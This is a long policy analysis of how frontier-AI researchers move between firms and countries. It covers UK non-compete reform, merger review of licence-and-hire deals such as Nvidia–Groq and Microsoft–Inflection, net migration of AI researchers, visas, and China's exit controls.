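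On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. He gave no detail of how the law would work, as Crane (2026) points out in the barristers' note *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would also look at long notice periods, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. If the government doesn't address these, employers can easily get round a ban. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to make more use of garden leave.

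### What happens when people can leave freely

The best-known argument that free movement helps an industry comes from a 1999 article by Ronald Gilson, a law professor, comparing Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both had strong universities and many start-ups in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had attributed this to a more open business culture. Gilson thought the law had shaped that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers moved often and took their know-how with them. He also argued that employers would not have chosen this themselves, because each firm would like to hire freely while keeping its own staff.

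Gilson's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two regions that differed in other ways, including the kinds of computers their companies made. Michigan provides a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, and in 1985 its legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting competition law. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to follow inventors from one employer to another. They compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes, before and after the repeal.

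Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to the others, so about 92 moved for every 100 who otherwise would have. The fall was roughly twice as large among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field and among those whose skills were particular to their employer. Frontier researchers are probably closer to these groups than to the average inventor. Patent records miss people who seldom file patents and moves to start-ups that never patented anything, so the study may understate the effect on the moves that matter most to newcomers.

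Google DeepMind is the closest case in AI, because it is based in London. According to TechSpot, former employees said that noncompete clauses often lasted six months for people working on Gemini and a year for senior researchers. Google defended the clauses as standard. One former employee called a year "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, also complained publicly about the rules.

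The clauses did not stop people from leaving DeepMind. Its ratio of arrivals to departures fell sharply after 2023, and Nolan reported that most of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, the kind of competitors the clauses are meant to keep staff from joining. But Zeki's figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including those in California, so we can't tell from them how many more would have left London without the clauses. In SignalFire's figures, Anthropic, which is based in California, kept its recruits about as well as DeepMind did, so a company can hold on to people without such clauses. The clauses may still have had an effect by making those who left wait.

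### How much a wait protects

A wait protects an employer's know-how only if the know-how ages. If it loses half its value every *h* months, the share left after a wait of *t* months is

V = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of six months, a quarter of the value is left after a year. Nobody has measured the true half-life, and it surely differs between a trick for preventing loss spikes and a sense of which research directions are dead ends, so the table also includes a slower rate.

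| Wait | Where such a wait exists or has been proposed | Value left, six-month half-life | Value left, two-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Limit under discussion in Britain | 71% | 92% |
| 6 months | DeepMind, some staff on Gemini | 50% | 84% |
| 12 months | DeepMind, some senior researchers | 25% | 71% |
| 18 months | Longest British notice periods | 13% | 59% |
| 48 months | Maximum clause in Florida | 0.4% | 25% |

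So at either rate, a recruit's knowledge would keep most of its value through a three-month limit, but most of it could be out of date after an 18-month notice period. This is one reason that limiting non-competes without limiting notice periods might change little.

The calculation exaggerates how much a new employer loses, because researchers bring general skill as well as recent knowledge. If half of a researcher's value is general skill that doesn't age, and the other half loses value at the faster rate, 62.5% of the total remains after a year's wait. But the new employer also goes a year without her work, which may be a bigger loss than the ageing of her know-how.

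Competitors also make discoveries independently. If they would have worked out a technique in four months anyway, the last eight months of a one-year wait before changing employer do nothing to protect it. At the frontier, where a different company can take the lead within weeks, much of a long wait probably just keeps a capable person idle.

### Who would gain from slower movement

Supporters of free movement say that newcomers need experienced people and that workers need to be able to leave. Twenty-two founders and executives, several from AI start-ups, made the first argument in an open letter to the British government in September 2026. Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reports that they want ministers to ban lengthy restrictions after employees leave and to curb long notice periods and garden leave. Inherent Labs, the start-up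 that published the letter, was created by former DeepMind staff, according to Сизов. Lyon reports that 87% of bosses of fast-growing companies named non-competes as a barrier to hiring in a study by the lobby group Enterprise Britain. These employers want to hire other companies' staff, so their answers are unsurprising, but the CMA, which does not stand to gain recruits, also regards access to talent as critical for high-growth firms.

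The argument about workers concerns speech as well as pay. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it made its rule on non-competes, said that they also chill speech and impede people's right to organise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*. A researcher who objects to something her employer is doing will find it easier to say so if she can work elsewhere next month.

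Employers reply that they need time to protect their investments. Mark Callaghan, an employment lawyer quoted by Ward-Brennan, said that many City employers see non-competes as essential to stop key people from leaving quickly with relationships, knowledge and business strategy. Hedgeweek reports that the hedge funds' trade association makes a similar argument about intellectual property. This argument applies at least as well to frontier AI, where a few sentences about a training method may save a competitor months of experiments.

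There is also a safety argument for slower movement. If techniques leave with staff and reach competitors within weeks, a developer that stops to test its model carefully may fall behind. If they took a year to spread, the leader could use some of that time for testing, though it might prefer to get further ahead. Waiting periods would not stop competitors from catching up in other ways, such as training on a model's answers, and they would also delay moves by people who know how to make models safer. Longer waits alone would not slow the race much, because the leading developer depends least on recruits from other companies.

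The signatories of the letter called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", meaning that each company keeps its restrictions because the others do. Suppose two similar companies each gain 2 by restricting their own staff and lose 3 when the other restricts its staff. Whatever the other does, each is better off restricting its own staff, but if both do so, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. A ban would help them both. But a leading developer has many secrets to protect and seldom needs a start-up's people. It might gain 5 from its own restrictions and lose only 1 from the start-up's, so it would oppose a ban for commercial reasons.

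A mandatory wait would also affect new companies more than established ones. If every recruit from a competitor had to wait a year, a developer with 2,000 researchers that planned to hire 100 from competitors would start the year about 5% short. A new company that planned a team of 20, with 15 from leading developers, would start with five people, and its investors might be unwilling to wait. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI together, took two years to release its first model to the public. A one-year wait in 2021 would have delayed the company by half that time.

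Non-competes can protect a newcomer in one situation, when a larger firm wants its staff. If Larkfield, the invented start-up, could hold its researchers to a one-year wait, the large firm could not hire ten of them right away. It would have to pay Larkfield to release them or buy the company, so more of the money would reach the owners. But the researchers would have less bargaining power, and the clause would not help Larkfield's founders assemble the team. A large firm can also afford to buy people out of their contracts, which a start-up usually can't.

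Longer waits would probably help the firms already ahead more than outsiders. They would also let those firms decide when to waive a non-compete, a power that a government might not want them to have. An employer could do so in return for, perhaps, a stake in the leaver's new company or a promise to rent the employer's data centres. Alphabet already invests in Discovery Loop and supplies its compute, though it had no power to make Jeff Dean wait.

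## Merger law and deals that are not mergers

A government that does not want to restrict individual researchers can still examine the deals that move whole teams. Competition authorities review large company purchases under merger law and can block them or attach conditions. In a licence-and-hire deal nobody buys the company, so it is unclear whether merger law applies. The British, German and EU authorities all take the view that it can, though only the British authority went on to judge a deal on its merits. The American authorities have not settled the question.

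### How merger review works

American merger law has two main parts. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 makes companies report large purchases before completing them. Congress added the second law because the authorities often learned of harmful mergers too late. Supporters compared separating merged companies to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

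Companies must report purchases of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses above a certain value, as Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *HSR Update*. If the large firm in the earlier example bought Larkfield outright for $200 million, whether it had to report the deal would depend on the size of both companies, because the price falls between the two thresholds listed in Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. The firm would have to report the deal if it had at least $267.8 million in assets or yearly sales and Larkfield had at least $26.8 million in assets. A start-up could easily have $26.8 million in chips and cash from its last funding round.

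Both companies send a form to the FTC and the Justice Department, and usually have to wait 30 days before they can close the deal. If one of the agencies is worried, it sends a "second request" for documents. The companies then cannot complete the deal until they have answered and, usually, waited another 30 days. The agency can let the deal through, negotiate changes or ask a federal court to block it. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that is generally sceptical of new antitrust rules, calculates that fewer than three in 100 reported deals lead to a second request.

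British companies do not have to report a merger, but the CMA can open a case itself, normally within four months of a deal becoming public. It asks whether two "enterprises" have come under common control. An enterprise can be part of a business. Control can be as little as material influence over a company's policy, so a minority stake may count. If the CMA sees a realistic prospect of harm to competition, a panel investigates in depth and decides whether harm is more likely than not.

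The European Commission reviews deals that give one company lasting control of all or part of another. Companies above its thresholds must report the deal and wait for permission.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Compulsory above the thresholds | Voluntary | Compulsory above the thresholds |
| Main size thresholds | Deal worth over $535.5 million, or over $133.9 million if both parties are large enough | Target has UK sales over £100 million; or the parties together supply 25% of something; or one party supplies 33% of something and has UK sales over £350 million | Combined world sales over €5 billion, and EU sales over €250 million at each of two companies |
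| First stage | 30 days | 40 working days | 25 working days |
| Test | May the deal substantially lessen competition? | Is a substantial lessening of competition likely? | Would the deal significantly impede effective competition? |

The third British threshold, in force since January 2025, works well for purchases of start-ups because it does not require the two companies to sell the same thing. The EU's main thresholds are poorly suited to these purchases because they are based on turnover, and a start-up can be worth billions while selling almost nothing.

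### Why licence-and-hire deals go unreported

If the large firm pays Larkfield $150 million for a non-exclusive licence and hires its researchers, it does not have to report the deal in the United States, and would not even at a hundred times the price. The FTC office that administers the reporting rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). On this view, the seller has not sold the technology, because it can still use it and license it to others. Hiring people is not a purchase of assets either. Meta's deal with Scale AI avoided the rules in a different way, through a 49% stake that press reports described as non-voting shares.

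The Clayton Act covers purchases that companies did not have to report, so these deals can still be illegal. The authorities can challenge a deal after it has closed, but by then the engineers have already moved to their new employer.

The FTC also has an anti-avoidance rule that requires it to ignore any device companies use to escape reporting and to look at the substance of the transaction. HSF Kramer reviewed the cases brought under the rule, and they involve much cruder schemes than a licence-and-hire deal. In the 1980s some investors had a bank buy shares for them and took the shares over later. Donald Trump paid $750,000 in 1988 to settle a case of this kind. In 2016 Canon wanted to buy Toshiba's medical-equipment business, and Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended. Canon paid $6.1 billion at once for options and a single non-voting share, while a shell company held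 the voting shares until the authorities approved the purchase. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each.

HSF Kramer argues that nothing similar happened when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology. Nobody held shares on Nvidia's behalf, and no hidden second step would have given Nvidia ownership of Groq. Groq still operates and can license the same designs to others. The firm accepts that the rule could apply if a licensor closed down soon after granting a licence, because the licence would then be exclusive in practice.

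FTC staff have taken a stricter view of motive, writing after the Canon case that a structure is an avoidance device if its benefit to the companies comes from skipping or delaying the report. If Nvidia's internal documents showed that it chose a licence to start work sooner, that would count against the company. Even then, the authorities would have to show that the deal was in substance a purchase, since otherwise there was nothing to report.

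### What the European authorities decided about Inflection

In a decision published in September 2024, the CMA found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under British law. According to Hannah Pittock in ProMarket, a competition-policy site at the University of Chicago, the CMA reasoned that Microsoft had hired nearly all of a team that was "at the core" of Inflection's business, and had obtained its know-how and a licence to its technology. This was more than Microsoft could have got by recruiting on the open market, and it let at least part of Inflection's business continue inside Microsoft. Inflection's sales were tiny, so the CMA must have relied on the parties' share of supply to take the case. It cleared the deal because it did not think Inflection was putting much competitive pressure on Microsoft.

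Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar view that November. German merger law can cover purchases above €400 million even when the target has few sales, as many start-ups do. The authority thought that hiring the staff and taking a licence together could amount to a merger, and the reported $650 million was high enough. But it found that Inflection did not have substantial operations in Germany, which the law also requires.

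The European Commission lost its case because of a court ruling on a deal outside the AI industry. EU law lets member states refer deals to the Commission even if the deals fall below its thresholds. In 2021 the Commission began accepting referrals from states that could not have reviewed the deal themselves. It did so when Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, was buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales. The Commission blocked the purchase and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it before the review ended. On 3 September 2024, a day before the CMA's decision, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the Illumina deal.

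Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. They withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the matter. But it said it considered the agreements a merger, because they gave Microsoft everything it needed to take over Inflection's place in the market.

The Commission can still review a small deal if the state that refers it has the power to review it. Several states have given their authorities such powers. Italy used its power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software allocates chips to AI tasks. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia challenged its right to review the deal. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, expected a ruling in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could lose much of the power over small deals that the Illumina judgment left it.

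Minority stakes have mostly escaped merger review too. The CMA decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify as mergers it could investigate. It found, for example, that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Microsoft faced a merger review for taking on a small company's whole team, but not for investing billions in OpenAI, then the leading company in the field. This suggests that merger law may not track who controls frontier AI.

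### The American authorities since 2025

In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the investors had rights to a share of revenue and to be consulted on some decisions, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, and give the investors sensitive information about a competitor. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

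FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson discussed licence-and-hire deals in a January 2026 interview. He said the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*. He did not think one rule could determine when hiring becomes a purchase. He blamed the previous administration for the deals' popularity, saying companies wanted to escape review "because the Biden Administration was trying to block all deals", according to American Action Forum.

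There is some evidence for this. A study cited by American Action Forum found that the agencies challenged five purchases of start-ups from 2011 to 2019 (2% of their challenges) and 14 from 2020 to 2023 (about 15%). But fear of Biden's officials cannot explain five of the nine deals in the earlier table, including the largest, because they came after January 2025, under an administration that has been friendlier to mergers.

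That spring, a senior member of the FTC's antitrust staff was blunter, arguing that the deals clearly amount to purchases of assets, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*. Companies that fail to report them could therefore be breaking the law, according to Kowarski (2026), in *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*. A week later, the two agencies asked the public whether the reporting rules already cover such deals. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), they expressed concern about deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". Having asked whether the rules cover these deals, the agencies will find it harder to persuade a judge that they obviously do.

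A federal court in Texas recently struck down the FTC's last revision of the reporting form, and an appeals court refused to keep the revised form in force in the meantime. According to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026), the FTC aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026, and the old rules were expected to apply into 2027.

### Nvidia's two deals

The Justice Department has gone furthest in investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq. Reuters reports in *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) that the department opened an inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, while most other reports say $20 billion. The department wants to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid review. Nvidia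 called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this defends the outcome but not the structure. Investigators could seek fines, but Stanciuc reports that few expect them to make Nvidia undo the deal.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. This is an ordinary purchase, far above the merger reporting threshold. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals and whether it would gain control of a main route by which models reach developers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Until then they remain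 separate, and the department can sue to block the purchase.

Nvidia probably structured the Groq and Hugging Face deals differently because it wanted different things from them. Groq's value lay in its chip designs, which Nvidia could license, and its engineers, whom it could hire. Hugging Face's value lies in its millions of users, so a licence and job offers would get Nvidia very little. The licence-and-hire structure is therefore most useful for deals with companies whose main asset is a team.

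In the EU, even the Hugging Face purchase could escape review. Bologa puts the company's yearly revenue at about $150 million, and at least two companies in a deal must normally reach €250 million for the EU to review it. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. The Commission could do so if a member state with the right powers referred the deal. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips.

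Nvidia is also in talks to take over Reflection AI, one of the developers founded by former Google DeepMind staff, or to invest more in it, according to Stan. A takeover would probably have to be reported, but a larger investment might not, depending on whether the shares carried votes.

### Whether hiring a team amounts to buying a company

Pittock gives the most developed argument that hiring a team can amount to a merger. Competition law treats hiring as buying an input, like steel or electricity, and is lenient towards it. That usually makes sense, because a company that loses an engineer can still compete with its factories, brand and customers. In frontier AI, she argues, a small group of researchers may be nearly all a company has, so a firm that hires them has absorbed its competitor, even if each researcher signs an ordinary employment contract. She adds that requiring companies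 to report such deals would not be enough, because an official who still saw the team as an input would approve them.

Pittock's argument depends on a start-up being able to get everything it needs besides its team, and she says that compute and data are increasingly available to anyone who pays. But Adept and Inflection were both short of money, and a team that can't pay for its next training run is not a competitor on its own. The argument fits Groq better, since a chip designer consists mostly of its engineers and their designs and can pay another company to make its chips.

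American courts accept that a company with few sales can matter to competition. NAAG, the National Association of Attorneys General, whose members can bring merger cases for their states, reviewed the precedents in September 2026. The Supreme Court has held that the Clayton Act deals in "probabilities, not certainties", so an authority can act before a merger does damage. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that companies can compete in research before they have products to sell, in a case about the same Illumina purchase over which the European Commission was defeated.

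In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger because the target had already committed or used up most of its reserves, so its past sales overstated its future strength. NAAG suggests that an AI start-up may be the opposite, with small sales and great promise. That could be true of some start-ups, but Inflection looks more like the coal company, because it had a strong record and not enough money left for what came next.

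*Acquihires and Antitrust*, which the think tank ICLE published on its Truth on the Market site in April 2026, argues against treating these deals as mergers, partly because their effect may not last. It says a transfer of people is too temporary to change the structure of a market, since they can leave again. Noam Shazeer did leave, though he went to another leading developer. Pittock replies that a later resignation doesn't bring back the start-up, its capital or the experiments it would have run.

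Defenders also say that a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology open to everyone. Senators Warren and Blumenthal replied in a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, quoted by HSF Kramer, that other companies would be licensing designs Groq no longer has the engineers to improve. That seems a good answer, because chips go out of date within a few years.

The last argument against reviewing these deals is that founders and investors need a way to sell. ICLE thinks that treating the deals as suspect would destroy value, and the threat of a long review could deter a buyer. But an ordinary sale also pays founders and investors, and it usually treats the rest of the staff better. The argument therefore supports quick reviews as much as no reviews, and most reviews are quick. Palo Alto Networks completed a $25 billion purchase of the security company CyberArk in February 2026 without an American challenge,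 according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

### Which remedies would have changed a deal

The FTC is considering compulsory reporting. This would add little paperwork, since the FTC estimates that the old form takes an average of 37 hours to complete. The hard part is defining what to report. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* warns that a broad rule could cover many ordinary licences. A rule requiring companies to report any large licence that came with more than half of the licensor's staff would have covered Inflection and probably Groq, and Adept if the price was high enough. It would have missed Character.AI, Covariant, Scale AI and Hume AI, where far fewer people moved. A rule based on founders' moves would cover nearly all nine deals, but also many cases in which a retiring founder takes a job with a customer.

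The FTC has widened its reporting rules before. Managing IP's *FTC changes premerger notification rules for drug patents* describes how the agency made drug companies report more of their exclusive patent licences, a rule that survived a court challenge. But the Texas court faulted the new form because the FTC had not named a single illegal merger that the old form had missed. The agency can now name several large deals that nobody reported, but it has not shown that any of them was illegal, and the only authority to complete a review cleared the deal it examined.

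Reporting would probably not have saved Inflection or Adept, because reviewers would have found their money troubles. It might have mattered for Character.AI, which had a popular chatbot in a market where Google was one of the leaders. It was most likely to matter for Groq, because Nvidia dominates AI chips. A second request could have delayed that deal for many months while Groq's engineers stayed at the company. Even then, California law would have let Nvidia hire them one at a time, although Groq's investors would have got nothing and some of the engineers might have refused.

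Conditions could have helped most in Meta's deal with Scale AI, which lost its largest customers afterward. An authority that reviewed the deal in advance could have required Scale AI to keep customers' data away from Meta and to let an outside monitor check that it did. Some customers might have stayed, though Google would have had to trust the arrangement to protect some of its most valuable secrets. Hugging Face is the obvious place to try this, because Nvidia has already made a promise that an authority could make binding.

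Fines on the present scale would not have deterred such deals. The American penalty for failing to report a deal was at most $53,088 a day in 2025. A full year at that rate comes to about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly paid for Groq's licence and staff. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales for not reporting a deal, but this is a serious deterrent only for deals it has the power to review.

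Unwinding a deal is the strongest remedy but the least practical. In an ordinary merger, a court can order the buyer to sell a factory or a brand. In the Groq deal, a court could cancel Nvidia's licence and release Groq's former engineers from any promise to stay at Nvidia, but it could not order them to return to Groq.

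## Movement between countries and what governments can do about it

Governments have more power over people who cross a border than over people who change jobs at home. They decide who may enter, some also decide who may leave, and many can stop a foreign company from buying a local one. How much these powers matter for frontier AI depends on where researchers already go, and three recent studies seem to conflict on that. One suggests that the flow of AI researchers to the United States has nearly stopped. Another found that Chinese researchers in the United States mostly stay. The third found that most of the people behind DeepSeek's models either never left China or went back.

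### What the fall in moves to the United States measures

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year alone. These percentages almost certainly describe net flows (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals alone, because the chapter has no other data on movement and Stanford HAI's website shows the same finding above a chart of net flows.

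The difference matters because a net flow can fall sharply while arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 764 leave, a net gain of 236. If departures rise to 974, the net gain drops by 89%, to 26, with no change in arrivals. A fall in arrivals from 1,000 to 790, with departures still at 764, would have the same effect.

Those net gains are close to the actual ones. The chart shows a net flow to the United States of 26.0 in 2025, as a 12-month rolling average. The average is apparently of monthly figures, since every country's value for 2025 is a whole number of twelfths. If so, the United States gained 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 over 12 months at the peak in 2022. The flow rose until 2022 and has fallen by 92% since, so it has not declined steadily since 2017.

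Zeki finds people through their papers, data and models, and its figures cover 21 countries, not including China. The net flows for these countries in 2025 add up to a gain of only four people, as one would expect if Zeki counted only moves among them. If so, the figures would leave out researchers who moved between California and Beijing in either direction. They may also leave out people who join companies that publish little.

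| Country | Net flow, 2025 | As a share of its AI authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +312 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | +62 | +0.18% |
| Saudi Arabia | +37 | +1.1% |
| Germany | −29 | −0.06% |
| Canada | −85 | −0.27% |
| India | −203 | −0.40% |

The United States still had a larger net gain than all the other gaining countries combined, which gained 190 people. No other country has picked up the researchers the United States stopped attracting. Part of the reason may be that fewer people are moving between countries. The consultancy BCG found that international moves by highly skilled people fell by 8.5% in the year to August 2025. But if arrivals and departures had both fallen by 8.5%, the American net flow would have fallen by 8.5% too, so most of the 80% drop must have some other cause.

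### Staying, arriving and never leaving

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked researchers who had already come to the country. They started with a sample of 675 authors with papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere, a loss of just over 2% a year. By then, 41 of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

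Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The sample also leaves out researchers who had gone home before 2019 and those who came later.

In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, June 2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

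Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where researchers in the United States went, while Johnston and Zegart traced where people who had worked on DeepSeek's models had been. Researchers who went to America and stayed there had little chance of entering the DeepSeek sample. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 870 stay and 100 return. If a Chinese company hires 50 of those who returned and 60 people who never left China, all of its American-trained staff have come home and more than half of its staff never left, although 87% of those who went abroad are still in America. If only 500 people go the following year, arrivals halve, but the share who stay need not change.

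The DeepSeek figures are also inexact. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) explains that the career data come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications that can confuse people with the same name. Their first study, of 223 authors, listed some as currently affiliated with a children's hospital or a drug company. It also recorded several moves between China and the United States for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, though published profiles describe a career spent in China. Such mistakes probably add foreign experience to the records of people who have none, which would make the home-grown share too low.

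There is also a bias in the other direction, because not all the authors were researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model had 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. People who label data are less likely to have studied abroad.

Even so, DeepSeek almost certainly drew mainly on people trained in China. In the first study, 49 authors had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for only one year. Johnston and Zegart's figures don't show China's independence from American training growing since then, although they think it has become clearer. The share of authors with only Chinese affiliations fell from 55.2% to 53.5%, and the share with an American affiliation rose from 24% to 30%.

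China's supply of home-grown researchers has grown across the field, though. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS samples, the share of leading authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. The share of all the authors who took their first degree in China rose from 29% to nearly half. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of the best Chinese researchers are staying in China from the start, but they call the data limited.

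### Researchers who went back

The ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China are important despite their small number. Two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, now one of the strongest Chinese developers.

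More senior people have moved since. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. At about the same time, another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. Matching careers by name can therefore confuse two people, and there may be as many moves that keep researchers in America as there are well-known returns to China.

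Nobody has a good count of these returns. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies showing a sharp rise in returns to China across many disciplines, but the AI researchers they followed were mostly not part of it. The senior people who have gone back had a stronger reason to return than earlier generations did, because they can now do frontier-level work in China and in their first language.

### Visas in the United States and elsewhere

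American companies that hire from abroad often use the H-1B work visa, which has an annual limit of 85,000 for most employers. Universities are exempt. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from outside the country. The order was to last 12 months unless he extended it, and a federal judge upheld it that December. A separate rule gave better-paid applicants more chances in the 2026 visa lottery.

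The fee was small for a frontier developer. Spread over a three-year visa, it came to about $33,000 a year, or 7% of the $450,000 base salary that Thinking Machines was paying some technical staff. For a university paying a postdoctoral researcher $65,000, it was about half the salary. The fee did not apply to foreign students who were already in the country and switched to a work visa, or to the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which has no annual limit. So it was hardest on universities and small start-ups that recruited directly from abroad, while the top laboratories' recruits could usually avoid it.

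The fee cannot explain much of the fall in Zeki's figures, because it applied only to the last three months of 2025. If the net flow fell 80% to 26 a month, it was already down to about 130 a month in 2024, from 325 at the peak. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a longer history of pressure on Chinese researchers, including visa delays from 2018, talk of banning all Chinese students, and prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed. The pressure may have done more to deter people who had not yet come than to drive out those who already had jobs, homes and often permanent residence.

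Other countries have tried to attract the people America puts off. Britain's Global Talent visa lets researchers come without a job offer if an approved body endorses them. In November 2025 Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers and promised a faster route for H-1B visa holders. Since October 2025 China has offered young science and technology graduates a "K visa" that does not require an employer's sponsorship.

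The results so far are small. Britain's net gain in 2025 was about 62 people, the second largest after America's, but its visa had already been open for five years and the figures don't show how many of the 62 used it. Canada lost 85 people, but its new funding could not yet have had any effect. Researchers who want to train frontier models need an employer with the chips to do it as well as a visa, and there are very few such employers outside the United States and China.

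### China's limits on travel

China restricts who can leave as well as who can enter. It has long required some university researchers, nuclear scientists and heads of state-owned companies to get permission to travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed permission too. In late September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to Newtalk's account of that report, the requirement is not a general ban, and officials plan to extend it to more people over time.

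Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives a translation of a Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences in the article last between six months and three years, but the article sets no limit for this offence, so in principle a ban could last longer than any non-compete clause.

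Lawyers disagree about how far the regulation reaches. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, interpret it as applying only to people who have committed a violation, so officials may not restrict someone merely because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, thinks it gives a clear legal basis for bans on anyone who might endanger national security, even if they have not broken a particular rule.

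The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because an older law already lets the authorities stop anyone from leaving if they think the departure could harm national security or interests. The approvals that Bloomberg described seem to depend on a person's job, so they probably rest on that law or on informal instructions rather than on Article 4. Officials must normally give written reasons for a ban, but not when doing so could affect national security, and they would likely claim that it could in the case of an AI researcher.

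China's internet regulator said the new rules target people engaged in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Song and Guan still advise technology companies to review the legal position before a core team moves abroad or an employee joins a foreign competitor. A cautious company could enforce the policy on its own staff even if the government issued no bans.

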